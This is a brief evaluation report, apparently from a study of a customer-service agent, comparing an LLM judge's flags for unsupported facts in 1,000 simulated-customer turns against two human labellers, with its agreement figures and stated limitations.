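> We checked 1,000 turns by simulated customers from 100 scripts, each run once with the same agent. The judge, gpt-4o-2024-11-20, read the script and all earlier turns and flagged 20 turns (2.0%) for unsupported facts. Two people labelled the same turns without seeing its verdicts and agreed on 20 errors (2.0%; 95% interval 1.3% to 3.1%, if turns are independent). The judge caught 8 of these errors, missed 12 and flagged 12 correct turns. We did not count withheld facts or early disclosure, and we discarded no conversations. We did not try another simulator or compare the simulated customers with real ones.

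The error rate is the same in both versions, but in the second it comes from the people's labels.
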